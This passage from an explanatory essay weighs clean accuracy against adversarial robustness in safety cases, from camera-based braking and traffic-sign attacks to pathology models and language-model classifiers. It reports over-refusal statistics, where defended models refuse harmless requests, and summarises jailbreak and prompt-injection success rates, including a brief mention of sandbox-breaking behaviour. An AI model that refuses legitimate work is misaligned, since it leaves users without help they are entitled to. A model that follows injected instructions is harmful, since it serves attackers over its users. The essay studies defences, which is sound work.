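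In the driving task, each network steered a simulated car from camera images, with 100 runs in each of four conditions. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash, but no network adversarially trained with a large budget drove safely. A larger network and a vision transformer tolerated heavy adversarial training best. The training images contained no autumn or night scenes, and adversarial training made driving in those conditions considerably worse, especially in autumn. The runs included no attacks, so they measure how much adversarial training worsened driving but not how many crashes it might have prevented during an attack.

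The gesture task gave a more favourable result. Lechner and colleagues collected 459 new test images and trained each type of network five times. These are some of the averages:

| Network | Training | Accuracy on new images | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | budget of 2/255 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| Small vision transformer | ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
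| Large vision transformer | ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer | budget of 8/255, with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Robust accuracy was measured on a different, easier set of images, so it can exceed clean accuracy, as it does in the last row. The attack was simple, and a stronger one would probably find more errors. Still, adversarial training with AWP did not reduce the large transformer's clean accuracy. But a developer who could have used the small ordinary transformer would lose 5 points of clean accuracy, and clean error would almost double, from 5.9% to 11.1%.

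On the LiDAR task, even using 16 times as many parameters raised accuracy by only a few points. The best network with a proven guarantee reached 78.7% accuracy, just below the 80% that Lechner and colleagues consider necessary for acceptable behaviour. They base this threshold on earlier tests with the physical robot, in which a network with 84.7% accuracy completed every scenario and one with 76.8% failed two. Those results would support any threshold between the two figures equally well. The researchers report the new networks' accuracy only on recorded scans.

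They conclude that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the improvements from newer methods by an order of magnitude. Whether robustness is worth that loss also depends on how often attacks occur, which neither study estimated.

### A safety case tested in a simulator

Borg and colleagues tested their pedestrian braking system, SMIRK, much more thoroughly, but not against attacks. Besides the limits on missed pedestrians and false positives, they require the detector to find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, locate them to within 50 cm and process at least 10 images per second. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it must miss a pedestrian no more than once.

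SMIRK also has a "safety cage", which rejects a detection if the image looks unlike the training data. A network compresses and reconstructs the image, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. An independent team tested the detector with and without this check:

| | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
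| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives. The safety cage cut them by a factor of 14 but made misses about 18 times as frequent. This trade-off exists even without an attacker, but it affects the security claim because the cage's added misses use up part of the permitted miss rate. If a robust detector's extra misses simply added to the existing ones, the maker could accept 3.8 percentage points of them instead of 6.8.

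About 92% of the added misses involved a road worker, the only adult man in the independent test set. Misses of this figure rose from 54 to 2,600 in about 69,000 images. An earlier internal test with other figures had shown almost no increase in misses. A maker therefore has to test both the detector and the safeguard on new people.

The requirement in the last row, as worded, allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. The complete system meets only the 3% limit.

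In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. The two collisions happened when the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in the other 13 scenarios. These results apply to clear daylight on a rural road with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Tests with simple shapes are also weak evidence of how SMIRK would respond to shadows, signposts or animals, and Borg and colleagues warn that simulators are particularly limited in generating such counterexamples.

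The safety cage could also create a weakness under attack. Once it rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so an attacker might need to cause only one rejection to stop the car from braking for a pedestrian.

### Attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition

Memory can also protect a vehicle. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four recent car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. It used three published attacks to try to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from the cars. The attacks were designed against other recognition models because the cars' own software is secret. The cars displayed every unaltered sign correctly, and the attacks succeeded in only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car (6.7%). The papers that introduced the attacks had reported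 an average success rate of 51.6% against models the attacks weren't designed for.

Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after it had disappeared, and cleared it only after driving past its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign has to work only once. If each of $n$ independent chances succeeds with probability $q$, the overall success rates are

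$$P_{\text{hide}}=q^n,\qquad P_{\text{false sign}}=1-(1-q)^n.$$

A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment has only a 35% chance of working at all ten of ten moments. A false sign that works just 10% of the time at each moment has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten. These figures only illustrate the difference, because they assume independent moments and successive video frames are not independent. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

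Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, however. The one car without it resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. Differences between the cars' recognition models probably matter as well. The results also do not show that adversarial training protected the cars, because the makers do not disclose how they trained their models.

A maker also cannot rely on the 6.7% average for its own car. On the vulnerable car, two of the six attacks on stop signs worked in all three runs. Three failed runs are less conclusive, because an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in 5% of cases. The tests took place on a car park roof in sunshine at 5 miles per hour, and the attacks were not designed for these cars. The results therefore suggest that published attacks rarely transfer, but they do not rule out that a better-prepared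 attacker could succeed.

### Cancer diagnosis

In medicine, the choice of architecture can provide some robustness without adversarial training. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify three types of kidney cancer on tissue slides from 897 patients, then tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. They compared a vision transformer with a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case of a given cancer type than to a random case of another type. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

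| Model | Training | AUROC, clean | AUROC, strongest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | ordinary | 0.960 | 0.429 |
| Convolutional network | adversarial | 0.954 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer | ordinary | 0.958 | 0.827 |
| Vision transformer | adversarial | 0.938 | 0.906 |

By these figures, the adversarially trained convolutional network balances clean accuracy and robustness better than the ordinary transformer. It scored 0.105 higher under attack and only 0.004 lower on clean slides, which is less than the variation between training runs. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend transformers for pathology because the ordinary transformer matched the ordinary convolutional network on clean slides and was much more robust.

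Adversarial training reduced clean performance more in a harder task, distinguishing two types of stomach cancer with only 191 training patients. It lowered the convolutional network's clean AUROC from 0.782 to 0.754 and the transformer's from 0.768 to 0.737. Without adversarial training, though, the strongest attack reduced the convolutional network's AUROC to 0, meaning it ranked every pair of cases in the wrong order.

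If the study measured brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the strongest of these attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.0015, about a twentieth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Saving the slide as an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels would round such a change away, so an attacker would have to alter the image after the software had loaded it. At a strength of 0.1, the attack changed the classification of 64% of image sections for the ordinary convolutional network and 61% for the ordinary transformer, so the transformer's advantage had almost disappeared. The study tested no strengths between these small attacks and 0.1.

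*Security in Transformer Visual Trackers* cites earlier work in which transformers were no more robust than convolutional networks when both had the same training. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested whether their transformer was more robust only because it had more parameters and more pre-training data, and found that a convolutional network with more of both was no more robust than their original one. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* is about attacks on large general-purpose pathology models, most of which use transformers. A hospital therefore cannot treat a transformer architecture as evidence for a security claim.

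Both cancer tasks used archived slides with known diagnoses, so the results do not show whether a pathologist would have noticed a wrong answer or how the error would have affected treatment. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues point out that a pathologist can check a cancer type directly, but not a prediction of how a patient will respond to therapy. AUROC averages over all decision thresholds, whereas a safety claim would need the rate of each dangerous error at the threshold the hospital uses, measured on its own patients and scanners.

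## Does the conflict appear in language models?

Defences against misuse also make language models refuse some harmless requests, but the number can be very small. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a defence that cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Claude, Anthropic's language model, from 86% to under 5%, but made it refuse an extra 0.38% of its users' conversations. Harmless requests are refused more often in fields such as chemistry and computer security, where they can look exactly like dangerous ones.

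### Needless refusals and failed tasks

For a chatbot, the counterpart of clean error is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model trained to refuse violent requests may refuse this one too. For an agent (a language model that uses tools such as a browser or email), the counterpart is the share of legitimate tasks that fail because of a defence.

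For language models, the counterpart of robust accuracy is the share of attack attempts that fail. Attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. In the terms used for the brake, resistance to misuse belongs to the security claim, although developers usually classify it as "safety".

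The human graders in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had to count explicit refusals as well as replies that seemed helpful but withheld the core information, or that focused on risks instead of answering.

Two benchmarks for over-refusal are in common use. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, and had another language model label each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Because both benchmarks consist of deliberately misleading prompts, their refusal rates do not measure how often a model refuses everyday requests. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful for comparing models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten public test sets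 and found that the classic over-refusal sets were close to saturated.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues added two smaller language models as classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks Claude's reply as it appears and stops it if the estimated chance of harm exceeds a threshold. They trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The thresholds set the operating point, much as $\beta$ does in TRADES. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench.

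Sharma and colleagues had people attack an early prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for practical use. An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74%. The 0.38% refusal figure comes from a third version, which guards only against chemical weapons and needed 23.7% more computing. It was tested with automated attacks. An assurance case that combined the prototype's human testing with the third version's refusal rate would describe neither system accurately.

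Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, improved the design in three steps. They first replaced the check on prompts with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. Then they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. A false alarm from the cheap classifier leads only to a second check, so it can be oversensitive without causing many refusals. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing its reply. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second classifier, and the two scores are then combined:

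$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

| System | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found | Computing cost of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 150% |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% |
| Final version | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% |

A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The classifiers were right to refuse some of the requests because they were harmful, so the share of needless refusals is lower than the overall refusal rate.

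The final version did better than the older design on all three measures, so some of the earlier loss was avoidable. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but this overstates the improvement, because their own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073%. The 2025 rate was also measured per conversation, whereas the later rates were measured per query.

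The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the older design's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties and target questions also changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

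Here too, worse results for some groups can be hidden in the average. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for questions about chemistry. The extra 0.38% amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations they sampled. That average is consistent with a hypothetical extreme in which 100 of the conversations were about chemistry and all 19 refusals fell among them, giving a refusal rate of 19% for chemistry.

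### Agents on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of tasks in which an agent must use several tools in sequence while reading material that contains planted instructions. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the easiest of these tasks. They trained one version further on example responses (SFT+), then on pairs of better and worse responses (DPO).

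| Model | User's task completed | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.8% | 4.2% |
| SFT+ | 31.8% | 0.9% |
| SFT+ and DPO | 28.2% | 0.0% |

The first round of training improved both results. The second seems to have reduced usefulness by 3.6 points and improved security by 0.9 points, but the confidence intervals for usefulness overlap so much that the loss may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 330 trials per model, and zero successful attacks in 330 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of 0.9%.

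Every trial included an attack, so these figures include no counterpart to clean accuracy. Measuring how the defence affects performance in ordinary use would require running the same tasks without attacks. The original model was also too weak to complete three quarters of the users' tasks, so it may have failed at some of the attackers' tasks for the same reason. A stronger model could have a much higher attack success rate before the defence is applied.

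Other defences restrict what the agent can do, which makes it less useful for a different reason. CaMeL has a language model write a program for the whole task before the model sees what any tool returns. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output and work out its structure, but CaMeL's program has to parse output that the model hadn't seen when writing it. In tests for *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the defence to several cooperating agents, CaMeL was reasonably useful only after the researchers had added a full description of the output format to every tool. They consider this a modest, one-time effort. If a developer skipped it, legitimate tasks would fail even without an attack.

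### Both rates in system cards

Anthropic published a system card, a report on tests and risks, for Claude Opus 4.1 (2025). According to the card, harmless responses to forbidden requests rose from 97.27% for the previous model to 98.76%, so harmful responses fell by more than half. Refusals of harmless requests went from 0.05% to 0.08%, a change well within the margin of error, and a conflict that small would not worry most users.

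The conflict is easier to see in tests of coding agents, because repairing software and breaking into it take the same skills. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but refused malicious requests least often. The tests did not include the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

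A new model can also improve on both, as some image classifiers did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra does better on both than the company's two previous generations. The test conversations were chosen because earlier models handled them badly, so they are better suited to ranking models than to estimating how often Astra refuses an ordinary user.

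### No agreed ε

The perturbation budget of an image attack has no counterpart for text. A prompt can be any length and about any subject, and a small edit can reverse its meaning while a complete rewrite may preserve it. Developers therefore describe attacks by where they take place, how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are active.

The results vary widely with these conditions. According to Anthropic's figures, as summarised by VentureBeat, none of 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical computer interface without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

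The rate for many attempts cannot be calculated from the rate for one. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% chance each time would give 86% after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate stayed well below that, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. A security claim therefore has to state the number of attempts and be supported by tests at that number.

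Different tests of a single model can also support very different claims, even when they all show an improvement. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections on average, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so about 0.2% succeeded. In an external test by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0%.

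The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But even if those were a random sample of the scenarios that matter, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

### What a refusal costs

The harm of a refusal depends on the user, whereas a missed pedestrian is dangerous whoever is in the car. Someone curious about a poison loses little if a chatbot won't discuss it, but a doctor treating a poisoned patient may lose time that matters. A benchmark counts each as one needless refusal. Weighing them properly requires estimating the expected harm, as it does for errors in the brake.

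The harm also depends on what happens after an alarm. When safeguards on Claude Fable 5 block a request, an older model answers instead, so the user gets a weaker reply rather than none. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in under 5% of sessions, sometimes in response to harmless requests.

A monitor that only flags conversations for later review can tolerate more false alarms than a system that interrupts users. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a monitor that blocks nothing and has a reported false-positive rate of 1%, which would be high if it interrupted users. Its false alarms take up reviewers' time and reduce users' privacy somewhat, since Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

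### Different safeguards for different users

A program's owner and an attacker can use exactly the same words to ask a model to find the program's security flaws. The right response differs between them, so no classifier that sees only the request can handle both correctly. This is the overlap problem from the impossibility proofs, with a perturbation budget of zero. A developer can avoid it by using information from outside the request, such as who is asking.

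OpenAI limited access to the most powerful cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Astra was the first model that the company placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that the public version reviews code and repairs flaws, but refuses more advanced requests such as writing a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI planned to give the advanced functions first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

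Anthropic gives such configurations separate names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but only vetted users get direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. In the pair's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic accepts that Fable's classifiers will block some harmless uses.

The two differ only in their safeguards, which allows an unusually clean comparison. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, reports from Anthropic's own results that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The post attributes the gap to cyber safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

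Some of this loss was probably also avoidable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. If they are, more than half of the earlier blocks added nothing to security. An outside test of both versions would be better evidence of this robustness than the company's assurance.

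Users cannot reliably get looser safeguards just by telling the model who they are. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that invoking legal authority made small models refuse more often, and it cites a similar result for stated authorisation in cybersecurity. Anthropic found the opposite failure in Mythos 5.1, which accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Checking identity outside the conversation avoids both problems.

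The vetting of users then becomes part of the security claim. A developer has to show that attackers rarely pass it or take over an approved account, because the looser safeguards will do less to stop them. The assurance case also needs separate figures for each configuration. A developer can't learn much about how often Fable refuses a chemist by testing Mythos, or about what an approved user could do with Mythos by testing Fable's resistance to jailbreaks.

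## Can the design spare both claims?

The fictional brake can stay within both limits if it runs Models A and B together and brakes whenever either one reports a pedestrian, but it will brake more often for pedestrians who aren't there. Newer training methods recover only a little of the clean accuracy lost in making a model robust, while classifiers that mix the outputs of an ordinary and a robust model recover more. Access controls and extra sensors can sometimes make a robust model unnecessary, but on a public road anyone can put a printed pattern in front of the camera.

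### Adjusting the training

An image's margin is its distance from the decision boundary. A margin slightly larger than the perturbation budget is enough to withstand every allowed attack. In 2021, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed a training method that reduces excessive margins. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports that adversarial training makes margins too large in the directions that attacks push an image. If training moves the boundary 20/255 away from a picture of a cat when 8/255 would be enough, the extra distance adds nothing to the security claim and may cause the model to classify some dogs as cats.

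*Robust Alignment* lists 59.2% clean and 23.8% robust accuracy for Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's method on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues, who wrote the paper, got 56.6% and 25.0% from their own run of plain adversarial training. The figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that the method's gain in clean accuracy comes with some loss of robustness.

Wang and colleagues also tested which training images matter for robustness. They picked out the images that the model would misclassify under an attack with only a tenth of the usual budget. Changing the strength of the training attacks on these borderline images affected clean accuracy but hardly affected robustness. Weakening the attacks on all the other images made the model much less robust. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker attacks on borderline images. It also blends two attacked versions of each image and trains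 the model to match its output for the blend to the average of its outputs for the two unattacked versions, weighted in the same proportions as the blend.

Wang and Liu found that, after adversarial training, an attack changed a model's raw scores less on images that still fooled it than on images it classified correctly. They conclude that training suppressed the attack's effect too much on the images that still fooled it, leaving the model with little information for placing the boundary. Their method, RPAT, trains the model so that its raw scores for an image halfway between the original and the attacked version are the average of its scores for those two. A simpler explanation for the finding could be that those images were already near the boundary, where a small change in score is enough to flip the classification.

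The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, each averaged over three runs except in the last row. MART and ReBAT are other variants of adversarial training.

| Network | Method added | Clean, before → after | Robust, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | RAAT | 82.9% → 83.7% | 46.7% → 47.9% |
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | RPAT | 82.9% → 83.2% | 46.7% → 48.0% |
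| ResNet-18, TRADES | RPAT | 79.7% → 80.0% | 47.6% → 47.5% |
| ResNet-18, MART | RPAT | 77.9% → 75.4% | 46.7% → 47.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, ReBAT | RPAT | 85.3% → 86.8% | 54.8% → 55.0% |

Ordinary networks reach about 95% on CIFAR-10, so even the largest gain in clean accuracy, 1.5 points, recovers only about 15% of the loss. Both papers rank methods by the mean of clean and robust accuracy, but a maker with two separate limits shouldn't choose that way. On the WideResNet, an older method that averages the network's parameters over training had 87.7% clean and 52.7% robust accuracy. Its mean is lower than RPAT's, but it would be the better choice if the security limit were 50% robust accuracy and clean errors were the problem.

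### Mixing two models

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combined two finished models instead of changing how either one is trained. For each class $i$, the mixed classifier computes

$$q_i(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x),$$

where $g_i$ is the ordinary model's probability for the class, $h_i$ is the robust model's, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the robust model. It then picks the class with the highest total.

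Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8. On a clean image of a pedestrian, the robust model gives 45% to "cyclist" and 40% to "pedestrian", while the ordinary model gives 99% to "pedestrian". The mixture correctly favours "pedestrian" by 52% to about 36%. Now suppose an attacker makes the ordinary model give 100% to "empty road", but the robust model still gives 70% to "pedestrian" and 30% to "empty road". The mixture is right again, by 56% to 44%.

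This works because robust models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues proved how much confidence is enough. At worst, the ordinary model gives all its probability to a single wrong class, which adds $1-\alpha$ to that class's total. The mixture therefore keeps the robust model's answer if, under every allowed change, that answer leads every other class by at least

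$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha=0.8$, the required lead is 25 percentage points. For $\alpha=0.5$ it is 100 points, so the robust model would have to assign all its probability to one class, and below 0.5 there is no guarantee.

A fixed weight is a compromise, since the ordinary model should get more weight on clean images and the robust one on most attacked images. Bai and colleagues therefore trained a third network to choose $\alpha$ for each image. They proved that if the neighbourhoods of differently labelled images don't overlap, some choice of weights makes the mixture right whenever at least one of the two models is right. But the weights in the proof depend on the correct answer, so the theorem doesn't give a developer a way to find them.

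On CIFAR-100, the adaptive mixture reached 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was about ten points higher than any other model's on RobustBench at the time, and only one of those models was more robust. Part of this gain may come from extra data, because the ordinary half of a mixture can benefit from large outside datasets.

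An attacker can also target the third network. If the attacker can make it output a small $\alpha$, the vulnerable model determines the result. Bai and colleagues included this strategy in their attacks and found that the mixture resisted the kinds of attack used in its training. A security claim would have to cover other kinds too. A developer who needs a proof can set a minimum for $\alpha$, provided that the robust model has a proven margin.

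### Braking when either detector reports a pedestrian

The brake can combine its detectors with a simpler rule that needs no extra training: it brakes if A or B reports a pedestrian. It then misses a pedestrian only if both detectors do, so

$$P(\text{both miss})\le\min\big(P(A\text{ misses}),\,P(B\text{ misses})\big).$$

In ordinary use, A misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians, so the pair misses at most those 10. Under attack, a single altered image has to make both detectors miss a pedestrian. B finds 600 of 1,000 pedestrians under any attack within the budget, so the pair finds at least those 600.

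This argument doesn't assume that the two detectors fail independently, because both learned from similar road images and an attacker will look for changes that fool both. If they did fail independently, the pair would miss 0.03% of pedestrians in ordinary use and 36% under attack. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Bai and colleagues, attacks aimed almost entirely at a robust model did little harm to an ordinary one. The pair may therefore miss fewer than 40% of pedestrians when the attacker knows only about B, but the maker can't claim this for an attacker who knows about both.

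The false-alarm rate $F$ of the pair has different limits:

$$\max(F_A,F_B)\ \le\ F\ \le\ F_A+F_B.$$

Suppose detector A reports a pedestrian in 0.1% of ordinary scenes that contain none, and detector B does so in 0.4%. The table compares the possible designs, including one that brakes only if both detectors report a pedestrian.

| | A alone | B alone | Either reports | Both report | Requirement |
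|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in ordinary use | 1% | 3% | at most 1% | 3% to 4% | at most 2% |
| Missed under attack | 90% | 40% | at most 40% | 90% to 100% | at most 50% |
| False alarms | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% to 0.5% | at most 0.1% | not yet set |

The either-model rule meets both limits on missed pedestrians, but it produces four to five times as many false alarms as A alone. Since ghost braking can be fatal, the brake also needs a limit on false alarms.

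The maker has some room to reduce false alarms. A alone keeps ordinary misses within the limit, so B's 3% ordinary miss rate no longer matters and the maker can tune B only for attacks and false alarms. For example, the maker could raise the confidence B needs to report a pedestrian. If this cut B's false alarms to 0.15% and raised its misses under attack to 48%, the pair would still meet both limits on misses, with at most 0.25% false alarms.

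Deliberate false alarms are harder to prevent. An attacker needs to fool only one detector to make the car brake on an empty road, and A is the easier target. The security claim therefore needs its own test of how often an attacker can do this. Requiring both detectors to agree would make this attack harder, but the car would then miss at least 90% of attacked pedestrians.

A maker might compromise by having the car brake hard if both detectors report a pedestrian and gently if only one does. In ordinary use, the car would brake hard for 96% to 97% of pedestrians. Under attack, it would do so for at most 10%, because the attacker has to fool only A to weaken the braking. This design is acceptable only if gentle braking prevents enough collisions.

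The either-model rule also keeps some of the earlier test evidence valid. The pair finds every pedestrian that A finds, so adding B causes no new misses. This holds only if the computer can run both detectors without delaying A, and if an extra detection never makes the rest of the system less likely to brake. A check like SMIRK's safety cage could violate the second condition. If it rejected an object because B's box looked odd, the car might then ignore that object even when A reports it.

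### Protection outside the model

The same reasoning applies if the maker adds a second sensor, such as a radar that misses 30% of pedestrians but isn't affected by altered camera images. If the car brakes when either A or the radar reports a pedestrian, it misses at most 1% in ordinary use and at most 30% under attack. It meets both limits without a robust model, although the radar adds its own false alarms. The maker has to justify excluding attacks on the radar from the threat model.

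Plausibility checks can help or harm, depending on how they handle a suspicious result. If the braking system briefly keeps a pedestrian in memory after the detector loses them, as some cars do with traffic signs, hiding attacks become harder but false alarms last longer. A check that discards implausible pedestrian detections reduces false alarms but can cause misses, as SMIRK's safety cage did.

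Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a template for arguing that such protection works. Their safety monitor surrounds a machine-learning component with guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and includes recovery actions for when something is wrong. In the brake, the guards might check that the car is on a permitted type of road, the camera is working and the detections are physically possible.

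The recovery action is the difficult part for a brake. A factory machine can often stop, but a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a collision. Slowing gradually and warning the driver is safer, but an attacker who can trigger this response can still disrupt traffic.

### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies don't need robust models at present. Their main reason is that attackers usually have easier options. Someone who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. Attackers with incomplete knowledge of a model also succeed much less often, at most 33% of the time in one study the paper cites, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

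They also calculate that if errors are equally harmful with or without an attack, and 1% of the inputs to a 95% accurate model are attacks, a robust replacement must be at least 94.05% accurate on clean inputs to be worthwhile. They assume, in the robust model's favor, that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that no attack on the robust one does.

For the remaining risk, Raff and colleagues recommend measures outside the model:

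- Companies can require registration or a cryptographic key before anyone can submit inputs.
- They can add hand-written rules that an attacker can't easily get around.
- They can retrain the model regularly, so that old attacks stop working.
- They can have people carefully relabel a random sample of predictions, which limits how many attacks could have gone unnoticed.

In one of Raff and colleagues' eight case studies, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a Chinese government face-recognition system, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office should have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys. Their suggestion is convincing because face recognition was an unnecessary weak point. In another case, researchers hid from face recognition by wearing a printed sticker on a hat, but Raff and colleagues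 point out that a guard would notice the sticker.

Their argument fits part of the brake's threat model well. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 8/255 probably has access to the electronics between the camera and the detector, and could perhaps command the brakes directly. The maker could have the camera sign each image cryptographically, so that the detector's computer would reject images altered on the way. If the threat model then excludes such attackers, the maker may not need Model B to meet the 50% limit.

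A printed pattern on a coat or a lamp post gets past this protection, because the camera signs every image it captures. The maker can't make pedestrians register, and no guard is there to notice the pattern before the car arrives. Relabelling images afterwards doesn't protect the person in front of the car. Regular retraining would require repeating many of the tests each time. Model B may not help much either, because its perturbation budget doesn't cover printed patterns.

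Raff and colleagues make exceptions that apply to cars. They consider robust models necessary when an attacker can take the product home and study it, as happened with an antivirus program whose detector could be fooled by adding harmless text to malicious files. Anyone can buy a car and examine its software. They also recommend robust models for governments, high-value targets and suppliers whose models end up in other companies' products, and for systems whose data attackers have already stolen. Other companies should still plan for robustness in the long term, because better conventional security eventually makes the model the easiest thing to attack.

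### Why detecting attacks is no easy escape

A maker could try keeping Model A and adding a program that detects and rejects attacked images. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a reliable detector would also solve much of the problem of classifying those images correctly.

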